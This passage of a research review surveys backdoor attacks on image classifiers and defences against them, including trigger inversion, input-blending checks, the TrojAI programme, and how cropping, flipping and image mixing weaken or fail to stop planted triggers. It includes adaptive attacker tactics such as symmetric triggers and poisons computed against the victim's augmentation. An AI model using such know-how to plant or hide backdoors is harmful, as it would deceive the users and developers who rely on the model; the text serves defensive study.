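Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the two kinds of image if the squared distance between their average features is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on how much either kind varies in any direction. The averages must be about 8σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 11σ apart if 5% is. The method may also work at smaller distances, but without a guarantee. An attack that needs very few poisoned images is therefore harder to rule out this way.

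The defender must assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, then remove one and a half times that many from each class, highest scores first, and retrain from scratch. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, the defender removes 375 of the roughly 5,000 images in each class. Most of the removed images are clean, but removing them did little harm, since accuracy on clean test images stayed between 92% and 93%.

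The attacks in these tests used relabelled images with a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. In most runs, at most a few poisoned images stayed in the training set. The hardest case was a single grey pixel on airplanes labelled "bird", where 57 of 250 poisoned images escaped removal. These were too few to plant the backdoor again, and the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class, which adds ordinary variation that could have hidden the trigger.

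Some attacks evade this check. In most tests for *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the check found none of the 100 poisoned images, even though the defender knew which class to examine.

### Reconstructing a trigger from a finished model

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) considered a user who has a finished model but not its training data. The user also needs some correctly labelled clean pictures and enough computing power to run an optimisation on the model. Making a clean model assign every picture to some other class takes a large change to the pictures, whereas in a backdoored model a change no larger than the trigger is enough to send every picture to the target class. Trigger inversion searches, for each class in turn, for the smallest change that sends every picture to that class.

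The changed picture x′ follows the same formula as a stamped mark, with a mask m as the opacity and a pattern Δ as the mark. For a class y, the search looks for the m and Δ that

minimise loss(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean pictures, where f is the model. The loss is low when the model assigns the marked pictures to y. The penalty |m| is the sum of the mask's opacities over all pixels, and λ sets how much it counts. Because every opacity can take any value between 0 and 1, a computer can calculate which small adjustments to the mask and pattern would lower the total, make them, and repeat. During the search, the program adjusts λ so that more than 99% of the clean pictures still end up in y.

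The result is one reconstructed trigger per class, and the user then checks whether any is unusually small. Suppose a model has seven classes, with mask sizes of 15, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 95. The median is 75. The distances from it are 60, 15, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 20, and their median is 10. Wang and colleagues multiply this by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data, to get a unit of 14.8. The class with a mask size of 15 is therefore 60/14.8 = 4.0 units below the median. A class more than 2 units below the median counts as backdoored, so the user would flag only this one.

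Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, and each had a class with an index above 3. The matching clean models stayed below 2. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, the test flagged the real target but also wrongly flagged 23 classes without a backdoor.

In four of the models, the trigger was a white square in the corner, and the reconstruction appeared in the same place with roughly the same shape. In another model, the trigger was a watermark of text and a symbol covering 7% of the picture. The search correctly identified the target class, but the reconstruction looked different, appeared elsewhere and had a mask size of 574, compared with 3,598 for the real watermark. A user could have learned from this that the model had a backdoor and which class it targeted, but not which watermark to look for.

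The search favours small triggers because it penalises mask size, which is area times opacity. A solid 4 by 4 pixel square has a mask size of 16. An overlay at 20% opacity covering a whole 32 by 32 pixel picture has a mask size of 205, even though a person might not notice it.

The test can miss a large trigger because its mask is not much smaller than those of the other classes. If the smallest mask in the example were 50 instead of 15, it would lie only 1.7 units below the median, and the test would not flag it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on traffic signs, the test failed once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, a mask size of 196 and about a fifth of the picture. The faint overlay, at 205, would exceed that limit unless the search found a more compact pattern with the same effect. With more classes, the test could detect larger triggers, up to 39% of the picture for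 the face-recognition model, because it took a larger change there to make the model predict an uninfected class.

The search returns any small change that works, whether an attacker planted it or it is a natural trigger that the model learned from ordinary data. Wang and colleagues regard their false alarms as useful warnings because those classes really were easier to reach. But this means an alarm is weak evidence that anyone tampered with the model. The outlier test also compares classes with one another, so it would lose its baseline if many classes had their own mark.

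A user can also repair the model with the reconstructed trigger. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training images, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those while keeping the correct labels, and trained the model on them for one more pass. The attack success rate fell below 7% in all six models. Training on clean images alone left the rate above 93% in the four models with the white square. Truong and colleagues later found that a little extra training on clean images removed most of the effect of their triggers, so this simpler repair evidently works for some backdoors and not for others.

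The search time depends on the number of classes. Searching one class of the face-recognition model took about 15 seconds, and searching all 1,283 took 5.2 hours. For the larger face models, with 2,622 classes, a full search could take up to 17 days. Stopping the search early, then finishing it only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others, cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

### Checking pictures as they arrive

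A user may not have the model's weights, for example because the model runs on somebody else's server. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed *STRIP*, which checks each incoming picture using only the model's class probabilities and a small collection of clean pictures. The user blends the incoming picture with a clean one and gives the result to the model. The blend of two ordinary pictures contains parts of two objects, so the probabilities usually spread over several classes. If the incoming picture contains a strong trigger, the model still gives the target class a very high probability, whatever the clean picture shows.

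The user repeats this with N clean pictures and averages the uncertainty, which information theory calls entropy:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for blend n. If one class gets 99% and another 1%, the blend contributes 0.08 to the average. If four classes get 25% each, it contributes 2. The formula measures how spread out the probabilities are within each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes. A model that predicted a different class for every blend, each with high probability, would still have a low H.

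The user flags a picture if H is below a threshold, which they can set from clean pictures alone. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean pictures had an average H of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 1% of clean pictures fall below 0.28, so a user who accepts 1% false alarms would set the threshold there.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed none of the marked pictures on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. It missed 1.85% of MNIST pictures marked with a white square, which is worse than the overall figure of below 1% in Gao and colleagues' summary.

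STRIP also detected triggers that Neural Cleanse has difficulty with, because it measures how strongly a trigger affects the model, not how much of the picture the trigger covers. Gao and colleagues laid the Hello Kitty cartoon over whole CIFAR-10 pictures at 30% opacity. Every marked picture had a lower H than every clean one, but the gap was narrow, with a maximum of 0.0024 for marked pictures and a minimum of 0.0035 for clean ones. With a small trigger at 10% opacity, STRIP missed 0.1% of marked pictures at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The experiments used pictures at most 32 pixels wide and no full-size photographs.

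Ten blends were enough on traffic signs and added about 6 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction. But the check can only flag a picture that contains the trigger, so running it on clean pictures before deployment doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor.

STRIP and the standard version of Neural Cleanse both assume that the trigger works whatever else the picture shows, and both papers acknowledge that backdoors without this property are harder to detect.

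### Can people recognise the trigger?

Mask sizes and entropies can suggest that a model has a backdoor, but finding a trigger such as a logo in a dataset, or keeping it out of the next one, requires knowing what it looks like. Interpretability tools, which produce pictures or descriptions of what a model responds to, might help. They are hard to evaluate on ordinary models because nobody knows what the tools should find. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues solved this by planting triggers themselves and asking people to identify them from the tools' output.

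They took a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained it for two more passes on data with 12 triggers:

| Kind of trigger | Triggers | Share of images poisoned | Success rate of the triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
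| Object that was already in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

A smiley patch, for instance, made the model answer "bullfrog". The patches were 64 pixels wide and placed at random on 224-pixel pictures. The researchers varied the patches' colours and blurred their edges so that the model couldn't just learn to detect a sharp border. For the object triggers, they changed only the labels, so that photographs with a fork were labelled "cicada". Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 2.9 points in total.

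They first tested 16 saliency tools, which highlight the pixels that most affected the model's answer. The tools had a large advantage because the pictures they received already contained the patch, and they only had to highlight it. Most still did not reliably outperform an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture and uses no information about the model.

The other nine tools had to create pictures from the model alone. One was TABOR, a descendant of Neural Cleanse whose inventors had already struggled with larger and more complex triggers. Others generated an image that strongly activates one neuron, or a patch that sends most pictures to the target class. For each trigger, 100 people looked at a tool's ten best pictures and chose from eight possible answers. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. However, the correct answer was always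 on the list, and a real defender has no such list.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports other researchers' attempts to do better. One entry set a new record on the multiple-choice test. The same network also contained four secret object triggers, a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, which entrants could look for by any means. Two of the five entries found all four triggers, two found the spoon and two other triggers, and one found only the spoon.

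One of the two complete solutions, TextCAVs, starts from words instead of pictures. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to turn a word such as "carrot" into a list of numbers. A small added layer converts this list into a direction in the suspect model's internal features. The user measures how much the score for a class, such as "drum", rises when the features move in that direction. Many words will score highly for ordinary reasons, so TextCAVs repeats the measurement on an unpoisoned ImageNet model and ranks the words by the difference. A trigger without a name, such as an arbitrary coloured pattern, would be hard to find this way.

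The other complete solution trained an image generator to make patches that cause the wrong answer, and compared the suspect model with a clean one. Clean ImageNet models are easy to get, but a user who has bought a model for an unusual task may have nothing to compare it with.

A third entry, FEUD, starts with a search much like trigger inversion, has CLIP describe the result in words, and uses an image generator to turn the result and the description into a clearer picture. The search includes a penalty for resemblance to the target class. Without it, the search may return a piece of a bullfrog instead of the smiley trigger, since pasting in a piece of a bullfrog is also a good way to make a model classify an image as "bullfrog".

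Across the 2023 tests and the competition, people using several tools identified all of the patch and object triggers, but the style triggers remained difficult to identify. This is encouraging for finding stickers and logos, although the patches covered 8% of the picture and worked more than 90% of the time, so they left a strong effect to find.

### TrojAI, 2019 to 2026

The US government also organised a long series of tests through the TrojAI programme, run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the design and results. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.

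Research teams wrote detectors to determine whether a finished model contained a backdoor. Separate teams evaluated the detectors on data withheld from the competitors, and NIST ran a public leaderboard. The programme began with detection and later added backdoor removal. It deliberately excluded the search for poisoned training images, because many organisations get their models from outside and never see the training data.

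Two approaches to detection emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model on any input. It is fast and worked best on small models, when the defender had a reference set to compare with. In large models the traces of a backdoor became too weak to stand out. Trigger inversion was slower, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. Methods developed for images often failed on text, and adapting them took the teams considerable work.

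The programme also found that models often develop "natural trojans" by learning incorrect shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut like a planted trigger. This finding supports Wang and colleagues' reading of their false alarms. Reese and colleagues add that the same tools can help find and fix ordinary flaws.

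They regard complete removal as unsolved. The methods in the programme reduced the danger, but a defender couldn't be certain that nothing remained. The repairs in *Neural Cleanse* look better, with attack success rates below 7%, but the researchers could measure this only because they had the original trigger. A defender who has only a reconstruction can test the repaired model against it but can't confirm that the real trigger behaves the same way, and the reconstructed watermark looked quite different from the original.

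### The trigger as a direction inside a vision transformer

The early methods were developed alongside convolutional networks. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) point out that defences which work well on those networks do significantly worse on vision transformers. Defences designed for transformers had mostly looked for unusual patterns in how the model compares parts of the picture, which works only when the trigger is a patch. The researchers therefore wanted to know how a transformer represents a trigger internally. They assumed full knowledge of the trigger, so their main experiments are useful for studying backdoors, not for defending against them.

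They took pairs of pictures, one clean (x) and one with the trigger added (xₜ), and averaged the difference in the internal features at layer l:

rˡ = average of (xₜˡ − xˡ) over all pairs

If the trigger has a consistent representation, adding r to the features of a clean picture should activate the backdoor, and subtracting r from the features of a marked picture should deactivate it. In a test on 33 backdoored models, where the trigger itself worked 97.7% of the time on average, adding r sent 93.7% of clean pictures to the target class. Subtracting r was less effective, raising the share of marked pictures classified correctly from 2.1% to 53.8%.

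They got a stronger result by changing the weights. After scaling r to length 1, they replaced each weight matrix W that feeds into the model's running internal representation with

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

This removes only the part of the layer's output that points along r. If r is (1, 0) and a layer would have produced (3, 4), it now produces (0, 4). The attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7% on average, while clean accuracy went from 82.8% to 82.0%. The backdoor survived when the trigger was a blended pattern on CIFAR-100, but the success rates of the other attacks fell below 5%. Marked pictures got their correct label 64.7% of the time, less often than clean ones. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the trigger covering or distorting the picture.

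Researchers can also use the direction r to follow a trigger through the layers. For fixed marks, such as a patch in one place, adding r to the features of every part of the picture set off the backdoor from the earliest layers. The transformer also collects information from the whole picture in one extra list of numbers and computes its answer from that list. Changing only this list had no effect in the early layers, then began to work within two or three layers. For triggers that vary from picture to picture, a single direction worked less well in the early layers.

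Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a detector that examines only the model's weights, so it needs no images or knowledge of the trigger. They designed it for stealthy triggers such as WaNet, which warps the image slightly, rather than for visible patches.

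## Why cropping weakens a trigger, studied from 2019

During training, a crop that cuts off the mark leaves the model with fewer examples that link the mark to the target class. At test time, even a small shift from cropping can move the mark to a place where the model has not learned to respond to it, so the trigger can fail even when the attacker planted the backdoor perfectly.

### Crops in training

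Developers training on CIFAR-10 commonly add a blank 4-pixel border to each 32-by-32 image, making it 40 by 40, and then cut out a 32-by-32 square at a random position. The square can start at 9 positions horizontally and 9 vertically, so there are 81 equally likely crops.

If an attacker puts a 3 by 3 pixel mark in the bottom right corner, and the horizontal starting positions are numbered from 0 to 8, a crop that starts at 4 or higher includes the full width of the mark. A crop that starts at 3 includes two columns of it, one that starts at 2 includes one column, and one that starts at 0 or 1 misses it. The same holds vertically. Of the 81 possible crops, 5 × 5 = 25 (31%) therefore contain the whole mark, 7 × 7 − 25 = 24 (30%) contain only part of it, and the other 32 (40%) contain none of it. If the attacker has poisoned 75 images, the model trains on about 23 whole marks in each pass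 through the data.

The 25 crops that keep the whole mark each put it in a different place, from the corner to 4 pixels further in, and only one leaves it where the attacker put it. Half of the time, a random flip then moves it to the left side. The model therefore trains on the mark in its original place about once in every 162 uses of a poisoned image. At test time, images aren't randomly cropped or flipped, so the mark is always in its original place.

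Losing the mark should weaken a clean-label attack more than a relabelled one. In a relabelled attack, a crop without the mark shows a cat labelled "bird". Thousands of correctly labelled cats contradict that label, so the mark remains the best clue in the crops that contain it. In a clean-label attack, a crop without the mark shows a bird labelled "bird". The attack of Turner and colleagues works because the model relies on the mark to fit these hard-to-classify birds. If the mark is missing from 40% of the crops, the model also has to learn the birds from their content, so it needs the mark less.

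Turner and colleagues tested their clean-label attack with random flips and what they describe as random crops of 2 pixels. If this means a border of 2 pixels instead of 4, the crops are milder than in the calculation above, since the whole mark survives in 9 of 25 crops and at least one pixel survives in all of them. Even so, a mark in one corner became "essentially ineffective" when the target class was "frog". So cutting, moving and flipping the mark was enough to defeat this attack, even without removing all of it.

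The solution was to repeat the pattern in all four corners, with each copy a mirror image of its neighbours. A crop that cuts off one side of the picture keeps the opposite side, so at least one corner mark always stays intact. With a 4-pixel border, 64 of the 81 possible crops keep exactly one mark, 16 keep two and one keeps all four. A left-right flip does not change the trigger.

The four-corner trigger worked about as well as the one-corner trigger without augmentation, and its success rate rose when augmentation was used. Turner and colleagues suspect that having to classify altered versions of each image makes the whole learning task harder, which pushes the model to rely on the trigger. Augmentation does not defend against a mark that it cannot remove. An attacker could also move a single mark 4 pixels in from both edges, where all 81 crops would include it, although a person might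 notice it more easily there.

For full-size photographs, the usual ImageNet procedure adds no border before cropping, so marks near the edge survive much less often. If a 256-pixel square photograph has a 20-pixel square logo flush with the bottom right corner, only 1 of the 1,089 possible 224-pixel crops contains the whole logo. At test time, the central crop removes 16 pixels from each side, leaving only a 4-by-4-pixel piece of the logo. A logo of 16 pixels or less would disappear.

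### A trigger that moves by a few pixels

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li and colleagues measured the effect at test time separately. They cropped the training images before stamping the mark on them, so it was in exactly the same place in every poisoned image. They also poisoned a quarter of the training set, so the model learned the trigger under nearly ideal conditions. When they shifted the mark by two or three pixels at test time, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%.

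An attacker who only supplies a dataset cannot reproduce these conditions if the victim trains with random crops, because the victim crops the images after the attacker stamps them, which moves the mark. The result applies when the attacker runs the training or the victim trains without random crops. For other models, it probably overstates how sensitive a trigger is to its position.

The trigger's position matters a lot, even though a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image. One possible reason is that filters at the edge also cover the blank padding that the network adds around the image, so a square that touches the corner produces a different response from the same square two pixels further in.

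Li and colleagues also made saliency maps of the model's answers. When the mark was in its usual place, the highlighted pixels were mostly on the mark. After they shrank and shifted the picture, the highlighted pixels followed the outline of the object, and the model classified the object correctly.

Changes in appearance had less consistent effects. The mark consisted of black and grey pixels. Making the grey ones darker sharply reduced the attack success rate, but making them brighter did not lower it. Changing the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation of the whole picture barely helped, as the attack success rate stayed above 92% in every test. Random noise also failed as a defence. In a model with a solid square as the trigger, the strongest noise reduced clean accuracy to 36.4%, and the trigger still worked every time.

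### Flipping or shrinking each test image

Li and colleagues proposed two defences, flipping and shrinking, which both move everything in the picture. Their shrinking method, ShrinkPad, places the smaller image at a random position on a black background of the original size. If a 32-pixel image shrinks to 28 pixels, only one of the 25 possible placements puts a corner mark back in the corner, and the mark is still slightly smaller than before.

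They tested these defences on CIFAR-10 against three attacks. Two added a 3 by 3 pixel square, either solid or at 20% opacity, and relabelled the poisoned images. The third was Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack with a faint symmetric trigger. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | Network | No defence | Flip | Shrink by 2 pixels | Shrink by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
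| Solid square | VGG-19 | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Solid square | ResNet-34 | 100% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Faint square | VGG-19 | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Faint square | ResNet-34 | 100% | 0.8% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Clean-label, symmetric | VGG-19 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Clean-label, symmetric | ResNet-34 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |

Flipping reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case, probably because most objects look natural when mirrored and developers often train on flipped images. Shrinking by 4 pixels reduced it by between 2.5 and 4.3 points, a noticeable loss for a user who has no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

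Flipping fails against the symmetric trigger because its left and right marks are mirror images, so they swap places and the model still receives the pattern it learned. If the user always flips the image, an attacker with an ordinary one-corner trigger could also get around the defence by stamping a mirrored mark in the opposite corner, which the flip would move to the trigger's original corner. ShrinkPad is harder to anticipate because it places the shrunken image at random.

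These defences need no clean data and no access to the model's weights. They also take almost no time, whereas Neural Cleanse took about 30,000 seconds on VGG-19. Neural Cleanse also reduced the attack success rate to below 1%, but it failed in a case where flipping or shrinking the image worked. Li and colleagues trained models with a trigger that covered the whole picture, a pattern computed to mislead a clean model. After Neural Cleanse repaired the models, the trigger still worked 100% of the time. Flipping the image reduced the success rate to 3.6% on VGG-19 and 0.7% on ResNet-34, and shrinking it reduced the rate to 12.4% and 6.2%.

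However, neither flipping nor shrinking removes the backdoor from the model, so it still works when someone uses the model without that step.

### Training on marks that move

An attacker can prepare for such defences by varying the position of the mark in the poisoned images. Li and colleagues flipped each poisoned image at random during training and shrank and shifted it by up to 4 pixels. They did the same to the clean images, because otherwise the model might have learned the resulting black edges as a trigger.

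The solid square now worked 100% of the time with every defence in the table, and the faint square at least 98.7% of the time. The clean-label attack succeeded between 86.0% and 98.7% of the time. On VGG-19, its success rate without any defence fell from 95.6% to 86.0%. A mark that varies more takes more examples to learn, and Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller number of poisoned images in this attack.

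The user can respond by shrinking the images further. When the defence shrank them by more than the 4 pixels the attacker had prepared for, the attack success rate dropped steeply. But shrinking them more would presumably reduce clean accuracy further, and the attacker can also prepare for greater shrinking.

A victim's random crops also move the mark, so they have much the same effect as this preparation. If the attacker has planted enough poisoned images to make up for the marks that cropping destroys, the victim's model may learn a trigger that works in many positions. Cropping during training can therefore make a backdoor harder to plant but more reliable once the model has learned it.

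Varying the mark's position during training also helps the attack work on photographs of printed images. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, printed marked CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far, which changes the size and position of the mark. A model trained with the mark in one fixed place classified all of the photographs they show correctly, while a model trained with the mark in varying places classified them all as "deer", the target class. They show only a handful of photographs, so these results demonstrate the effect but do not measure its success rate.

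*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested how a patch's position affects a different kind of clean-label attack, in which no training image contains the patch. The attacker changes the pixels of some training images by at most 16 levels out of 255, so that training on these images adjusts the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on images with the patch would. In a basic version of the attack, a patch fixed in the bottom right corner succeeded 19% of the time, and a patch at a random position succeeded 34% of the time. This comparison does not show whether varying the position helped or whether the corner was a bad place for the patch.

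### The earring trigger

A trigger can work poorly in some parts of a picture even if no crop removes it. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers wearing seven everyday objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers, temporary tattoos and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photographs in total and trained face-recognition models on them, relabelling those that showed the trigger as one target person. The training code flipped the photographs, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 10% of their width or height.

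When a quarter of the training photographs were poisoned, six of the seven objects had success rates between 81% and 100% on three network architectures. Flips, rotations and shifts therefore did not stop an attack that relabels the poisoned photographs at this poisoning rate. The seventh object, earrings, reached only 69%, 85% and 58%. Earrings also reduced clean accuracy, to as low as 63% on one architecture, DenseNet.

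The tattoos were about as small as the earrings and worked well, so size was an unlikely cause. Wenger and colleagues then used image editing to put the same objects on and off the face, and trained new models for each position. On the VGG16 architecture, the success rates were:

| Trigger | On the face | Off the face |
|---|---|---|
| Earring | 99% | 69% |
| Bandana | 98% | 72% |
| Sunglasses | 99% | 81% |

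The earring worked as well as the other objects when it was placed in the middle of the face, and the other objects worked less well when they were placed on the neck. A map of the regions that most affected the answer showed that the model relied on facial features even when the photograph contained the earrings. Wenger and colleagues conclude that triggers fail in face recognition when they are not on the face.

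This fits how they trained the models. They started with face-recognition networks and adjusted only the last two layers. The earlier layers may have passed on little information about anything beside the face, and poisoned data could not change those layers. A network trained from scratch might learn the earring more easily. Shifting the images during training could also have moved some earrings out of the frame, and the experiments do not separate this from the effect of the earring being off the face.

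The results on DenseNet are less clear. Sunglasses on the neck had a success rate of 100%, compared with 95% for sunglasses on the face, and the off-face bandana reached 95%. But clean accuracy was only 82% with the neck sunglasses and 64% with the off-face bandana. Wenger and colleagues found that models trained with off-face triggers often identify clean photographs as the target person, probably because they have linked some facial features in the poisoned photographs to that person's name. Such models make the same mistake on many marked photographs, so the trigger may not account for all of the successes.

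### Mixing training images

Some developers use stronger augmentation than crops and flips to make their models more accurate. Mixup blends two training images and mixes their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangular piece of one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to each image's share of the area. Cutout blacks out a random patch of an image and leaves the label unchanged.

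Suppose every truck image in the training data has a small mark, and the training code combines one with an unmarked deer image. If mixup blends them equally, the result has the mark at half strength and the label "half truck, half deer". The strength of the mark still matches the share of "truck" in the label, so the model can still rely on it. CutMix might instead cover the marked corner with a piece of the deer image, leaving most of a truck but no mark. Or it might paste the marked quarter of the truck image onto the deer image, giving a full-strength mark and the label "25% truck". In both cases the mark poorly predicts the label, and the model does better if it learns what trucks look like.

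Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested this with patches of 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 images that kept their correct labels. With every image of the target class marked, CutMix reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 36%, and mixup did not reduce it at all. These figures are averages of only four runs. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, repeated the experiment with 20 runs and different pairs of classes. They counted how often marked images of one other class ended up in the target class:

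| Training | Attack success, 10% of class marked | Clean accuracy | Attack success, whole class marked | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45.6% | 94.3% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Mixup | 23.9% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 95.1% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

When the whole class was marked, the baseline model lost about 9 points of clean accuracy because it had learned the patch instead of the class, and CutMix recovered almost all of that loss. With 10% of the class marked, CutMix also reduced the attack success rate much more than the spectral method of Tran and colleagues, which left it at 48.3%, or activation clustering, which left it at 44.0%.

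In the same paper, Borgnia and colleagues tested mixing against more elaborate clean-label attacks. Mixup cut the success rate of the attack by Turner and colleagues from 65% to 25%, and CutMix cut it to 15%. The success rate of the attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* fell from 60% to 20% with mixup and 10% with CutMix. That of Poison Frogs, which targets a single chosen image, fell from 80% to 5% with either method. A later single-image attack by Zhu, which surrounds the chosen image with several poisoned ones in the model's feature space, still succeeded 70% of the time with mixup and 50% with CutMix.

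Mixup can be a better defence than CutMix. Witches' Brew, another attack on a single chosen image, spreads small changes over the whole of each poisoned image, so CutMix cannot remove them by covering one region. CutMix reduced the attack's success rate only from 90% to 75%, while mixup reduced it to 45% and four-way mixup, which blends four images, to 5%. But the attacker can take the defence into account. When Borgnia and colleagues computed the poisoned images on a model trained with the same augmentation as the victim's, 55% of the attacks succeeded against four-way mixup. Four-way mixup also lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 87.5%.

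*Sleeper Agent* was also hard to stop, perhaps because the attacker applies augmentation while computing the changes. Mixup lowered its success rate only from 85% to 70%. Souri and colleagues reduced it to 13% by training with added noise, but clean accuracy dropped to 70%.

Mixing works less well on a model that already has a backdoor. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) reports attempts to remove backdoors by training with mixup or Cutout. For a BadNets trigger, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 68% with mixup and 28% with Cutout. For the Trojan attack, it fell to 96% with mixup and 50% with Cutout. The Cutout patches were 3 by 3 pixels. The paper concludes that augmentation helps only when its changes resemble the trigger. *DeepSweep* (2020) had more success by using augmentation both to retrain the infected model and to transform the test images, and reports that this combination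 weakened eight common attacks.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In recent work, augmentation again weakened attacks that were not designed to withstand it. *A Robust Attack* (2025) applied random combinations of augmentations to several older attacks. On MNIST, the success rates of BadNets, blended patterns and SIG, which overlays a faint wave, stayed below 60% for much of the training. SSBA, the attack with hidden text, stayed at around 80%, perhaps because its trigger is not confined to one place. On CIFAR-10, SSBA was again the strongest of the older attacks but reached only about 43%. The paper's own attack, built to withstand augmentation, stayed close to 100% on MNIST but was considerably less stable on CIFAR-10.

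*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) uses mixup to defend semi-supervised learning, in which developers label only some of the training images and the model guesses the labels of the rest. An attacker can hide marked images among the unlabelled ones. The defence first blurs the images to weaken the mark and gives less weight to the guessed labels during training. These two steps cut the attack success rate from 90% to 1% but also reduced clean accuracy. Mixing the images afterwards was meant to recover some of that accuracy without helping the attacker, since it spreads any remaining marks over images of all classes. In self-supervised learning, where the model trains without labels, *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) found that a variant of CutMix could lower the attack success rate by itself.

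Developers can also enlarge a training set with images from a generative model. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested clean-label attacks on datasets expanded fourfold with such images. Most existing attacks became weaker on average, and COMBAT lost 14.84%. Generated images probably do not reproduce a faint trigger exactly, so they dilute the poisoned originals much as a crop without the mark does. But an attack designed for this setting succeeded almost every time on small versions of CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. On a dataset with 196 types of car, its success rate was 39.91%, which the paper attributes to the large number of classes.

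## Watermarks learned by accident, and the overlay test, from 2019

Models sometimes learn marks in photographs as triggers even though nobody planted them. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined two models trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that converts the edges and textures in each region of a picture into numbers and gives each number a fixed weight. The other was a convolutional network. They ranked horse pictures above other pictures about equally well, with an average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%, so their scores did not show that they worked differently.

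The researchers then calculated how much each pixel contributed to the score for "horse". Their method divides the score among the parts of the model that produced it, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. In the network, most of the score came from the horse and its rider. In the Fisher vector classifier, much of it came from the lower left corner, where about 20% of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. The pictures came from the photo site Flickr. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the organisers and participants of the PASCAL challenge overlooked the tags for many years.

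Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited some pictures, because such a map of contributions doesn't show what the answer would be without the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's answer stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". They show only a few edited pictures, so we don't know how often the tag changes the classifier's answer.

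The design of the Fisher vector classifier may have made the tag easy to learn. It computes separate numbers for fixed regions of the picture, including the lower left quarter, so a tag in that corner always affects the same numbers. The network trained on five crops of each picture and their mirror images, so the tag's position varied. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not test whether this explains the difference.

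Neural networks can make the same kind of mistake. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edge of the picture. The developers had added the padding to make every picture square, and it was mostly plain blue in the aeroplane pictures. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a deep network that learned to separate PASCAL's horse pictures from ImageNet photographs did respond to the copyright tags.

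*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) shows how the effect grows with the share of marked pictures. Models were trained to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark on a varying share of the training pictures. When 25% had the watermark, accuracy differed by only 3.6 points between clean and watermarked test pictures. As the share rose, the difference reached 50 points, with the model answering "zebra" whenever the watermark was present and "horse" whenever it was absent. At 25%, the watermark already ranked about 2.3 on average among 12 parts of the picture, ordered by their contribution to the answer. A developer who checked these contributions could have noticed the problem well before it had much effect on accuracy.

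### Text and hospital markers in chest X-rays
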